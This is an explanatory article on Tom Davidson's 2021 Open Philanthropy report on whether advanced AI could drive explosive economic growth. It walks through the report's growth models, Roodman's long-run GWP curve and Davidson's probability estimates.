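# How the 2021 Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth shaped the "most important century" argument and later models of AI takeoff

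## What was the 2021 growth report, and why did Open Philanthropy want it?

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* is a research report by Tom Davidson, an analyst at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, which published it on 25 June 2021. Davidson asked how likely the world economy is to reach "explosive" growth, meaning more than 30% a year, before 2100. At that rate it would double every two to three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years at the roughly 3% annual growth since 1900. He judged explosive growth plausible, though far from certain, if artificial intelligence becomes able to replace human workers across most of the economy.

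Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics gave it a reason to reject a forecast about AI that strongly influenced how it spent money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, later drew on the report for a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in human history. Davidson went on to model how quickly AI might take over mental work, and economists and forecasters have debated the underlying mechanism ever since.

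### A funder that wanted its beliefs tested

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reported having given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its staff chose causes by comparing their importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether money can help solve the problem), according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Vision*. In 2020 it recommended over $200 million in grants to causes including GiveWell's top charities, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform and the risks of advanced AI.

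Comparisons of that kind depend on beliefs that no trial can settle, such as how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's, or whether AI will transform the world in twenty years or two hundred. In a 2016 post that Coefficient Giving still hosts, Karnofsky used the word "worldview" for a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour one kind of giving over another. A funder with the wrong worldview can waste most of its money even if it runs every grant well.

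The organisation responded with a research programme tentatively named "worldview investigations". In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky wrote that staff would identify the debatable views that drove their choice of causes, examine the arguments for and against each, and publish material that outsiders could criticise. His example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. He wrote that he would see a major benefit if the work changed either the organisation's views or those of people who disagreed.

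The work went slowly. A year later, Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that it was much harder than he had expected. The questions spanned several academic fields and didn't fit the methods of any, so each analyst had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in one. The team dropped its other AI questions and put everyone on whether there was a strong case that transformative AI could plausibly arrive within a couple of decades. Davidson was the only person hired for this work that year.

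Five reports came out of the effort. In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022), Luke Muehlhauser treats them as one series totaling about 1,185 pages. David Roodman (2020) fitted an equation to the growth of the world economy over some 12,000 years and extrapolated it. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. Ajeya Cotra (2020) used that estimate, among other evidence, in a draft forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Davidson then wrote a report on "semi-informative priors" in March 2021 and the growth report in June.

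Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thinks one-off papers of under a hundred pages rarely change anyone's mind on questions this large, because they cannot be thorough enough to build on. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that researchers do better to publish small pieces early, so that critics can shape the work before it becomes a long report. That concern is fair, because the programme was meant to be tested publicly and few outsiders will check a thousand pages.

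The March report shows the style of the series most clearly. Karnofsky retells its thought experiment in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Someone goes into isolation on the day AI research starts, learns each year only how long people have been trying, how much effort they have put in, and that they have not yet succeeded, and must decide what to expect. The math comes from the sunrise problem, in which an observer who knows no astronomy has seen the sun rise N days in a row and must estimate the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace's classic answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2). If each sunrise is replaced with a year in which nobody built human-level AI, and the count starts in 1956, Davidson's default, then 65 such years leave a 1 in 67 chance that someone builds it the next year.

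Davidson adapted this method to measure effort by researchers' time and computation as well as calendar years. His best guesses for the chance of AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100. The method deliberately ignores what is known about how AI works, so the figures are only a starting point, and Karnofsky used them that way. If the record of past failure alone still leaves a 20% chance this century, a forecaster who claims a higher chance needs evidence, but not an overwhelming amount.

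### Cotra's forecast and the objection from economics

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra described transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To make that measurable, she set the threshold at growth ten times faster than today's. Davidson puts her threshold at roughly 20–30% annual growth in gross world product (GWP, the total value of what the world produces in a year).

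She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, based on quantities from biology. She spread her probability over several of these "anchors" and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* recounts, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected when that much computation would become affordable, and estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned her first readers that the numbers were "very much in flux".

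Because Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on growth, economists could challenge her forecast without knowing anything about neural networks. If growth stayed at about 3% a year until 2100, no AI built before then would be transformative in her sense. So if economists had strong grounds to expect that growth rate, her 80% would have to shrink to whatever small chance they left open for faster growth.

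Cotra's definition also hides a step in the argument. Her method estimates when a system with certain abilities becomes affordable, but her definition concerns the system's effect on the economy. Davidson's plain-language summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), gives the same 80% probability by 2100 for "human-level AI" and for AI that drives growth of 20–30%. The two probabilities can only be equal if human-level AI more or less guarantees that growth. An economist could therefore accept every step about computing power and still reject the forecast, so the growth report had to examine the link between capable AI and fast growth as well as the general outlook for the economy.

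And economists do expect steady growth. Davidson found three ways in which they project the economy to 2100, and all three leave almost no room for an explosion:

- Some researchers extrapolate the growth of income per person statistically. They assume that growth wanders around a fixed long-run average, which puts 30% more than 25 standard deviations away from their central estimate of about 2%.
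- Others build up future output from its inputs, and typically assume that technology in the leading countries keeps improving at its recent rate.
- Christensen and colleagues (2018) simply asked experts on growth, whose average forecast for income per person was 2.1% a year. Every expert was at least 90% sure that growth would stay below 5%.

Davidson's reply to the first two is that they assume the answer. Forecasters who fit their models only to data from after 1900 and fix the long-run rate in advance have excluded a break in the trend without weighing how likely it is. The survey is harder to dismiss, because experts can take a possible break into account, and he calls it the most compelling evidence on the other side. His caveats are that the respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, that the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900–2000 and did not mention advanced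 AI, and that it included no questions about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely. These caveats are reasonable, but they show only that the experts may not have considered the question, not that considering it would have changed their answers.

Davidson concluded that "economic considerations don't provide a good reason to dismiss the possibility" of transformative AI this century. This removes an objection to Cotra's forecast but doesn't support her dates, which she based on computing power. Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, far below her 80%, and he also found stagnation highly plausible. He suggested that, on one respectable reading of economic history, AI able to do people's work should speed up growth by restoring an old feedback between ideas and output. He presented this as a view economists could plausibly hold, without claiming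 that they do.

The people around the report were close to the forecast it was checking. Karnofsky prompted the investigation, and Cotra, whose forecast it was, gave Davidson extensive guidance throughout, so the outside reviews matter more. The growth economists Ben Jones, Chad Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl commented on the report. Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec and Philip Trammell, who all work on the economics of AI, reviewed drafts in depth, as did Ben Garfinkel, Carl Shulman and Roodman. Davidson linked to the reviews of everyone who gave permission, so readers can see their objections, which journals seldom allow. He noted that he had changed the report significantly since some of them wrote. The report did not go through a journal's peer review, so no editor could have refused to publish it.

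### The growth concepts the argument uses

GWP is the world's population multiplied by average income. If 8 billion people earn an average of $12,000, GWP is $96 trillion, and it doubles if either number does. Davidson uses electrification to illustrate what 30% growth would mean. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between about 1880 and 1950, which would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

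Economists usually model output as Y = A × Kᵅ × Lᵝ, where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other durable equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. In a bakery, K is the ovens, L the bakers and A the recipes and know-how. The exponents α and β determine how strongly output responds to capital and labour. If α is 0.4, roughly capital's recent share of income, doubling the ovens with the same bakers multiplies the bread by 2 to the power 0.4, or about 1.32, which is a third more bread. Davidson illustrates these diminishing returns with laptops. The first billion, given to the workers who most need them, raise output a good deal, but after ten billion, another billion hardly matter because nobody is free to use them.

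An input is *accumulable* if more output leads to more of it. Ovens are accumulable because a bakery can spend part of its takings on another one. If an economy produces 100, invests 20 and loses 15 of its equipment to wear, its capital grows by 5, and a larger output would have let it grow by more. Labour is not accumulable, at least in rich countries since about 1880, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. It was accumulable in poor farming societies, where more food meant more surviving children. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a later review of the same arguments, describes labour as probably the only key input today that cannot readily grow along with the economy.

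*Increasing returns* means that doubling every input more than doubles output. Building an exact copy of a factory, with the same machines and number of workers, doubles output. The second factory needs no new inventions because both can use the same design at once. Economists therefore call ideas "non-rival", a point Davidson takes from Paul Romer's 1990 work. If the design also improves so that each factory makes twice as much from the same machines and workers, then doubling all three inputs has multiplied output by four. For growth to feed on itself, however, returns have to increase across the accumulable inputs alone, and they don't when labour isn't one of those inputs.

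But ideas also get harder to find, which slows growth. Over the last 80 years the number of researchers has grown exponentially, yet income per person in the leading countries has kept growing at the same rate. Each further 1% of technological improvement has taken more research than the last. Davidson uses an estimate from Bloom and colleagues (2020) which implies that once technology has doubled, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes about eight times as much research effort, if the output of research rises in proportion to the effort. Models with this feature are called "semi-endogenous", and Davidson gives them about a 75% chance of being the right explanation of modern growth. They are also why he worries about stagnation, because a population that stops growing will eventually stop supplying extra researchers.

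Last comes the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Formally, it is the percentage by which producers shift the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. Davidson's illustration of a low elasticity is a cheese sandwich, which someone makes in three steps: bake the bread, make the cheese, put them together. If machines do the first two steps a thousand times faster and a person still does the third by hand, sandwiches come out no faster than that person can work. (Unless customers are happy to eat the bread and the cheese separately, in which case the slow step stops mattering.)

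The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of 1. If one unit of labour and one of capital, weighted equally in the standard formula, produce an output of 1, the effect of multiplying the capital by a hundred depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 1.98, and no further amount of capital can raise it past 2. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to about 30 and keeps rising as capital is added.

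## How could AI restore the feedback that once sped up growth?

Davidson gives three arguments for explosive growth. The main one is that AI able to do people's work would restore the old loop between output, people and ideas, with machines in place of the extra people. He also shows that ordinary models of modern growth, which don't draw on ancient history, tend to produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour. For readers who distrust all such models, he argues from ignorance that growth has sped up enormously in the past and, since nobody is sure why, nobody should be confident that it won't do so again.

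### Why more ideas once meant more people

In his plain-language summary, Davidson supposes that every 100 new ideas, such as farming methods that feed more people or customs that prevent illness, allow the population to double. The small, poor population of ten thousand years ago might have needed 3,000 years to have the first 100 ideas. The larger population that followed might have needed 1,000 years for the next 100, and an even larger one only 300. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how growth would speed up as each batch of ideas enlarged the population looking for the next one.

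The feedback loop broke around 1880, when rising output in the richer countries stopped leading to larger populations, though populations kept growing for other reasons. New ideas kept raising output, but the gains went into higher incomes instead of larger families. Because ideas were getting harder to find, a steadily growing research workforce could only keep economic growth steady.

If AI systems could come up with ideas as well as people can, they could design better chips, write software that lets each chip run more AI systems, and create wealth that pays for more chips. All of this would increase the number of AI systems looking for ideas.

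To put this into a growth model, Davidson uses a deliberately extreme case. Google announces tomorrow that it has robots able to do any job a person can do, for less money. Total labour is then the number of human workers plus the number of robots, and firms can spend part of their output on building more robots. Labour has become accumulable again. His comparison of the three periods turns on that one property:

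| Period | Is total labour accumulable? | What more ideas lead to | Growth of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | Yes. More output fed more people. | More output, then more people, then more ideas | Speeds up |
| About 1880 to now | No. More output made people richer, and they had fewer children. | More output, then richer people, then more ideas | Roughly constant |
| A world of AI robots | Yes. Output can buy more robots. | More output, then more AI systems, then more ideas | Speeds up |

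The middle row matters most. The theory of accelerating growth implies that acceleration should have stopped once extra output no longer led to more labour, so a century of steady growth counts in its favour, though it would otherwise look like evidence against it. This also makes the theory harder to refute, since the only period with good data is the one in which the feedback loop wasn't operating. Most papers on very long-run growth instead emphasise a one-off change around the industrial revolution. If they are right, AI has less of an old mechanism to restore.

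### The arithmetic of the loop

One simple set of equations covers all three rows. Let output again depend on technology, capital and labour:

Y = A × Kᵃ × Lᵇ

The exponents a and b now add up to slightly less than 1, and the shortfall stands for land, which nobody can make more of. Technology depends on past research:

A = Zʳ

where Z is the total research effort so far and r measures how much technology that effort buys. An r of about 0.33 corresponds to the eightfold rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole US economy implies for each doubling of technology. They work with a parameter φ (phi), which describes how the level of technology affects the difficulty of the next advance. Each year technology rises by an amount proportional to Aᵠ times that year's research, and this makes r equal to 1/(1 − φ). Their φ of −2.1 gives an r of 0.32.

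Substituting the second equation into the first gives Y = Zʳ × Kᵃ × Lᵇ. Suppose society spends fixed shares of its output on research, machines and adding workers, and that Z, K and L have all doubled. If r + a + b is greater than 1, output has more than doubled, and so has spending on research, machines and workers. But the stocks this spending adds to have only doubled, so each now grows by a larger percentage a year than before, and growth accelerates. If the sum is less than 1, each grows by a smaller percentage, and growth slows.

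With round, illustrative values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, 0.1 is left for land. Before 1880 all three inputs grew with output, and the sum is 0.33 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.23. Doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2 to the power 1.23, or about 2.35, so inputs that had been growing by 1% a year grow by 1.17% a year after the doubling.

After 1880 labour drops out of the sum, which falls to 0.63. Doubling research and capital then multiplies output by only 1.55, so growth slows by nearly a quarter with each doubling and would eventually fade away. Growth continued because the population kept rising for other reasons. With these numbers, a workforce growing by 1% a year sustains output growth of about 1.6%, or 0.6% per person. Actual income per person has grown faster, at about 2%, helped by better education and a rising share of people working in research, which the equations leave out. Once robots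 can do everything that workers do, labour's 0.6 returns to the sum, bringing it back to 1.23.

This matches the condition in Davidson's Appendix C for a simplified version of Roodman's model. Growth accelerates in that model if a + b > −φ/(1 − φ), which rearranges to r + a + b > 1. Roodman reran Bloom and colleagues' analysis on the assumption that output pays for research, and got a φ of −3, or an r of 0.25. The sums then become 1.15 and 0.55, and the conclusions don't change. With a + b at 0.9, the feedback loop would fail only if r fell to 0.1. So if AI can replace every worker, the argument survives the most obvious reason to doubt it, which is that ideas are getting harder to find.

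An r above 0.7 would also be a problem, because the combined returns to research and capital would then exceed 1 even without labour. Growth should then have accelerated throughout the twentieth century, which it did not. Roodman's estimate from data since 10,000 BCE implies an r of 1.25, but using only data since 1000 CE lowers it to 0.43. Davidson suspects that the longer series picks up one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research and business.

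AI could restore the feedback without taking over all work. If machines take over a fraction f of the work, 0.6f moves from labour's exponent to capital's. The sum passes 1 when 0.63 + 0.6f > 1, or when f reaches about 62%. At 50%, growth is still steady, but with a workforce growing by 1% a year it rises from 1.6% to about 4.3%. With Roodman's lower r of 0.25, the threshold is 75%.

The tipping point also depends on the inputs to research. The equations above assume that output funds research as it does machines, so research can expand whenever the economy does. In another model in Appendix C, capital and labour do the research directly, and scarce labour holds it back. If capital's exponent is c in both research and the production of goods, and r is a third, growth accelerates only when c + c/3 is greater than 1, or c > 0.75. Davidson compares this with capital's recent share of income,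 about 40%. He thinks the share could reach 75% by the end of the century, though not in the next couple of decades. But he reports that it rose by only about 5% over the previous 20 years. Even if that means five percentage points, reaching 75% at the same pace would take another 140 years, so automation would have to speed up for growth to accelerate this way before 2100.

A sum above 1 implies that growth will speed up, but doesn't determine how soon it reaches 30%. If the growth rate rises by 17% each time the inputs double, the inputs would have to double about 14 times before growth was ten times faster. Cheap robots would probably also raise growth directly, because each unit of investment would buy more labour. In the models Davidson studied, growth could still take a few decades to reach 30%, since firms must first build enough robots to add noticeably to the human workforce. He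 expects it to happen within years, but doesn't give his reasons in the report.

Taken literally, a sum above 1 also means that output becomes infinite on a particular date. Davidson replies that scientific theories often hold only within limits, just as Newton's mechanics works well for cars but fails near the speed of light. Reinvestment will stop raising output once people are using the available matter and energy as well as possible, but that gives no reason to think the limit is close.

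### When capital can replace labour

In ordinary growth models, investment can be enough to speed up growth, without a feedback through ideas. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus uses a model in which technology, A, improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. If the elasticity of substitution between capital, K, and labour is above 1, labour becomes less important over time and output approaches A × K. Capital then grows at a rate of s × A − δ, where s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Because A keeps rising, growth does too, though it never becomes infinite.

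Suppose people invest 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If capital produces a third of its own value annually, the capital stock grows just over 3% a year. To grow 30% a year, it would have to produce 1.4 times its own value annually. So even with an elasticity above 1, technology has to improve a great deal before the economy grows explosively.

Keeping land fixed gives a more cautious result. Davidson bases this version on *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), by the economist Robin Hanson. Growth settles at c × g/(1 − c), where c is again capital's exponent and g is the rate at which technology makes capital more productive. With c at 0.3, growth is 0.43 times g. If machines take over half of labour's 0.6, growth is 1.5 times g, and if they take over all of it, 9 times g. Full automation therefore raises growth about twentyfold, but growth doesn't keep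 accelerating after that. In Hanson's more detailed version, the productivity of computers doubles every two years, and full automation raises growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

When research is also part of the model, it matters where capital can replace labour. Davidson works through the cases in Appendix C:

| Where the elasticity is above 1 | When growth accelerates | If φ is about −2 |
|---|---|---|
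| Neither goods nor research | Only if φ is above 1 | No |
| Goods only | If doubling capital and labour doubles output | Yes, unless land holds output back |
| Research only | If φ is above 0 | No |
| Both | If returns to capital outweigh the rising difficulty of research | Yes |

For the last row, Davidson assumes that doubling both capital and labour multiplies output and research by 2 to the power 0.9, to allow for fixed resources. In the condition, 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 is then well above 1 − φ = 3. The "research only" row is a problem for anyone who expects AI scientists alone to transform the economy. It requires a φ above 0, which means that existing technology makes further advances easier, but Bloom and colleagues find the reverse for the economy as a whole.

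Davidson still expects fully automated research to lead to explosive growth. His main reason is that finding ways to automate the rest of the economy is itself research, so AI scientists could move the economy from the "research only" row to the "both" row. He adds that φ may be much higher in the fields that determine how cheaply people can make AI systems, with estimates of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software. In a toy model, he shows that favourable returns in those fields alone could increase the number of AI systems fast enough to speed up progress everywhere else.

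As Davidson acknowledges, the feedback through ideas and the feedback through investment both rest on increasing returns to inputs that output can buy. They therefore aren't independent reasons to expect explosive growth, and both arguments would weaken if economists turned out to be wrong about those returns. The models with an elasticity above 1 also treat labour as a single thing that machines can either replace or not, but real jobs differ a lot in how easily a machine can do them.

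### Automating one task after another

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built those differences into *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, the economy produces output by carrying out many tasks, some done by people and others by machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so, as with the cheese sandwich, the task the economy does worst holds back the rest. Within a task, machines can replace workers once it is automated.

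Automating a fixed set of tasks gives the economy a single boost. Suppose 100 workers do 100 tasks, and machines take over half of them. The workers move to the other half, so each remaining task has two workers instead of one. If no task can substitute for another, output can double, provided there are enough machines to keep up on the automated tasks. Growth then stops, because the same number of people are doing the same 50 tasks.

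Automation sustains growth only while it continues. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks and output grows at a constant rate. For output to grow by 30% a year, the economy would have to automate about 23% of the remaining tasks annually if tasks can't substitute for each other at all, or about 12% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. These illustrative calculations leave out other sources of growth. Growth accelerates if the fraction automated each year rises. Davidson gives the example of automating half the remaining tasks in one year, two thirds in the next and three quarters in the one after, which leaves people with 50%, then 17%, then 4% of the original tasks. He considers such a pattern plausible but does not predict it. People need never run out of tasks, but technology has to keep improving so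 that capital can grow fast enough.

Davidson puts more weight on this account of how AI could cause explosive growth than on those based on the tipping point in capital's share or the elasticity of 1. He concludes that explosive growth would require AI to greatly speed up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in producing goods, doing research and deploying new technology. His rough test is a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top-quality human worker could do remotely. He believes virtual workers would soon develop whatever robots the economy still lacked.

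Davidson himself lists faults in the model. In the model, workers move to new tasks instantly, which would exaggerate growth. Adding a new task to the economy can only reduce output, which is strange for a model of technological change. And if some essential tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back to the rate it would have had without automation, which is the starting point for many economists' objections. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies Aghion and his co-authors' approach, with almost identical mechanics, to the automation of AI research.

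### What follows if nobody understands growth

Davidson thinks it is reasonable to reject all of these models, since good evidence for choosing between growth models is scarce. But he argues that a reader who does so has no grounds for ruling out explosive growth. An economist in 1750 who had never seen growth above 0.3% a year, and concluded that 3% was impossible, would have been wrong. To be confident that growth will never jump again, someone has to know why it jumped before and why those causes no longer apply.

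Hanson described history as a series of steady growth rates with sudden shifts between them, and tentatively predicted another shift by 2100, to an economy that doubles every two weeks or less. Davidson doubts that anyone can predict the date of a shift from so few examples, but says that people who believe in past shifts still need a reason to think there won't be another.

The argument is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it gives no particular reason to expect growth of 30% rather than 6%, or to expect it this century rather than the next. Davidson accordingly gives explosive growth only a 2% chance if nobody develops AI powerful enough to drive it, and that figure also covers brain emulation (running human minds as software) and radical biotechnology. Nearly all of his expectation of explosive growth comes from theories about what AI would do.

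### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Davidson found that economists' explanations for steady growth are a surprisingly weak reason to expect it to continue. In many models, growth stays exponential only if a parameter has one exact value, which economists call a knife-edge condition.

The parameter φ is the clearest example. In the best-known early models of research-driven growth, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth because φ is exactly 1. If φ were 0.9, growth would fade towards zero, and if it were 1.1, growth would rise until output became infinite. Two opposing effects determine φ: researchers use up the easy discoveries, and they use earlier discoveries to make new ones. Nothing connects these effects closely enough to make them balance exactly. Davidson compares assuming that they do to giving one tennis player a broken arm and the other a broken leg, and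 expecting the injuries to cancel out.

Models that attribute growth to capital have the same difficulty. In Marvin Frankel's 1962 model, people learn better methods as they accumulate equipment, and doubling the equipment per worker must make each worker exactly twice as productive. Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, said of this kind of model that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck".

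The objection has less force over a few generations than over the very long run. Suppose that doubling the equipment made workers 1.87 times as productive instead of twice (a γ of 0.9 in Frankel's notation), with capital's exponent at 0.4. Growth would then fall by about 4% of its value with each doubling of capital, so four doublings would take it from 2% a year to about 1.7%. Americans' average income rose about fourteenfold between 1870 and 2016, a little under four doublings, so γ could miss the exact value slightly and growth would still look steady for more than a century. Davidson similarly notes that someone who believed Frankel's model couldn't tell from twentieth-century growth whether the condition held exactly or only nearly. But this also means that steady growth could continue to 2100 even if the condition held only nearly.

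Davidson took the exceptions seriously. The economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models needs a knife-edge condition for steady exponential growth, but he and Davidson agree that some of these conditions are reasonable. In a 2020 paper, *Robust Endogenous Growth*, Pietro Peretto claims to do without one. In his model, new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly, which stops growth from exploding. Davidson objects that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, while many industries have become more concentrated. He also suspects that the model depends on an exact value for how firms' fixed costs rise with technology. Peretto confirmed to him that growth would not be exponential if those costs rose with technology to the power 0.9. The paper still slightly raised Davidson's expectation of steady growth.

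Semi-endogenous models, which he prefers, need only a population that grows at a constant rate. This has been roughly true for a century, and the natural explanation is that people reproduce in proportion to their number. Technology then grows at r times the growth rate of the research workforce. If r is one third, a workforce growing 3% a year improves technology by 1% a year.

The United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply this century. Other sources of growth are also running out, because the share of people working in research and the level of education can't rise forever. Davidson cites an estimate by John Fernald and Charles Jones (2014) that the rising research share accounts for 58% of growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. A projection by Peter Kruse-Andersen (2017) puts average growth in income per person at 0.45% a year until 2100, without accounting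 for slower population growth.

Davidson takes stagnation as seriously as an explosion because both forecasts come from the same theory. If research needs a growing number of minds, growth slows when the population levels off and accelerates if machines can add minds faster than population growth did. Steady growth would then be a temporary phase that lasts as long as the population keeps growing.

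### From the models to a probability

In the main text, Davidson gives a more than 30% chance that people develop sufficiently advanced AI in time for explosive growth this century, and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth follows if they do. Multiplying the two gives a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century.

Appendix G gives a higher figure, about 30%, using the same two steps with central estimates instead of lower bounds. Davidson puts the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 at about 45% and the chance that it leads to explosive growth at about 60%, which multiply to 27%. The small chance of explosive growth without such AI adds about one point, and he rounds the total to 30%. He considers the 10% a robust minimum and the 30% his best guess, though he warns that on a different day he might guess as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

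| Growth of world income per person this century | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | About 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than twenty years, without reaching explosive growth | About 8% |
| Roughly the recent range, 1.5–5% a year | About 25% |
| Below 1.5% a year | About 40% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Slow growth is the most likely single outcome, and growth continuing as before has only a one in four chance.

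Davidson's 60% chance of an explosion if the AI arrives comes from economics. For the 45% chance that it does arrive, he combined Cotra's forecast, a survey of AI researchers and his own estimate from the sunrise method, with weights of 70%, 15% and 15%. He took a cautious 50% by 2080 from Cotra's framework, where her own best guess was about 70%, but her framework still supplies 35 of the 44 percentage points that he rounds to 45%. The overall 30% is therefore not an independent check on the forecast that prompted the investigation.

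He got that 60% by multiplying an 80% chance that advanced AI would tend to cause explosive growth by a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. He had done very little research on the bottlenecks. If asked for the overall number directly, he would have said about 75%, so the 60% may be too low by his own judgement. For the 80%, he started from his confidence in theories that explain growth by ideas, which came largely from how well they explain growth over the last 12,000 years. He raised the number to 90% because other models also predict an explosion, then lowered it again because no model has been tested on an economy in which machines can replace everyone.

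## Does the historical record support that feedback?

If more output once led to more people, and more people to more ideas, growth should have been speeding up for thousands of years before 1880. Growth is far faster now than in ancient times. The dispute is about whether it rose gradually as the world economy got bigger, as the feedback implies, or jumped once or twice for other reasons.

### One curve for twelve thousand years

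David Roodman, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, looked for a single curve to describe the whole historical record. He set out the mathematics in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) and summarised it for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

He first assembled figures for GWP back to 10,000 BCE. For population he used a 1978 compilation by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and for income the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, which begin in the year 1. His series starts with 4 million people living on $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. This gives a GWP of $1.6 billion, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed that income per person had risen in step with population, so the early part of the series is mostly a record of population.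 It shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans grew richer after the Black Death.

The curve comes from a short equation for the growth rate, g:

g = s × Yᴮ + δ

Here Y is GWP, s and δ are constants, and B determines how the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. The growth rate is the same at any size if B is 0, and rises as the economy gets larger if B is above 0. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46%.

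Each doubling then takes only about 68% as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes 20 years, the one after takes under 14, and all future doublings together take about 63 years. A smooth curve can therefore reach infinite output on a particular date, which is 2047 for the simple version of Roodman's curve.

Roodman also built a version of the model that includes randomness, using mathematics that financial economists developed to price options. In this version, a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy and so affects all later growth. In one of twenty simulated histories, the economy took off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still had not by 5000 CE. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But in simulations starting from the 2019 economy, the chance of avoiding it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the median date was again 2047,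 give or take 16 years. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year in which growth exceeds 30%, and found a median of 2043 with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

Roodman takes his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable and could surge or collapse, rather than as a forecast. In one simulation, he added natural resources that the economy uses up as it grows, and output rose sharply and then fell to zero.

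Roodman's curve includes only gross world product (GWP). He shows that standard growth models behave much like it once output feeds back into every input, including population and technology. But the curve's good fit is evidence that growth accelerated, and only indirect evidence that feedback between output and ideas caused the acceleration.

### Where the curve misses

Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but this match is less impressive because Roodman fitted the model to the same data. He therefore ran a harder test, fitting the model only to data before a given date and using it to predict the next figure.

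GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the model by then included the fast growth of the preceding decades. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1990, GWP has been below the median prediction, with every figure between the 20th and 30th percentiles. For 2020, the model's median prediction was growth of about 7%, roughly twice the actual rate.

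The forecast date also depends on which data go into the model. These are the years by which half of the simulated futures reach infinity, as Roodman reports them:

| Data | Median year |
|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (his preferred series) | 2047 |
| Same, with every figure lowered in line with its uncertainty | 2050 |
| Same, with every figure raised in line with its uncertainty | 2043 |
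| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's alternative GWP series, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE to 2019 | 2041 |
| World population instead of GWP | 2175 |

Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the date at which projected output becomes infinite. Allowing for the uncertainty used in the second and third rows, which ranges from 1% for the year 2000 to 100% for 10,000 BCE, moves the date by only three or four years. Davidson wrote that no such check moved it by as much as five years, which slightly understates the effect, since De Long's series moves it by nine. Recent data matter more, and adding the figures for 2010 and 2019 extended the record by nineteen years and moved the date from 2031 to 2047.

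The robustness to errors in the ancient data is also less reassuring than it looks, because any series that starts slow and ends fast will give a B above 0, whatever happened in between. When Davidson left out the early data, the model still gave a better than even chance of explosive growth by 2100 if the series began in 1300 or earlier, but not if it began in 1600.

Also, when Roodman fitted the model to a million years of data, it implied a 98% chance that the economy of a million years ago would never take off. He answers that ideas could not spread quickly before people had language, which they acquired 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. That is a fair reason to leave out the earliest figures, but it doesn't explain why the series should begin as late as 10,000 BCE. It begins then because earlier data are even more conjectural.

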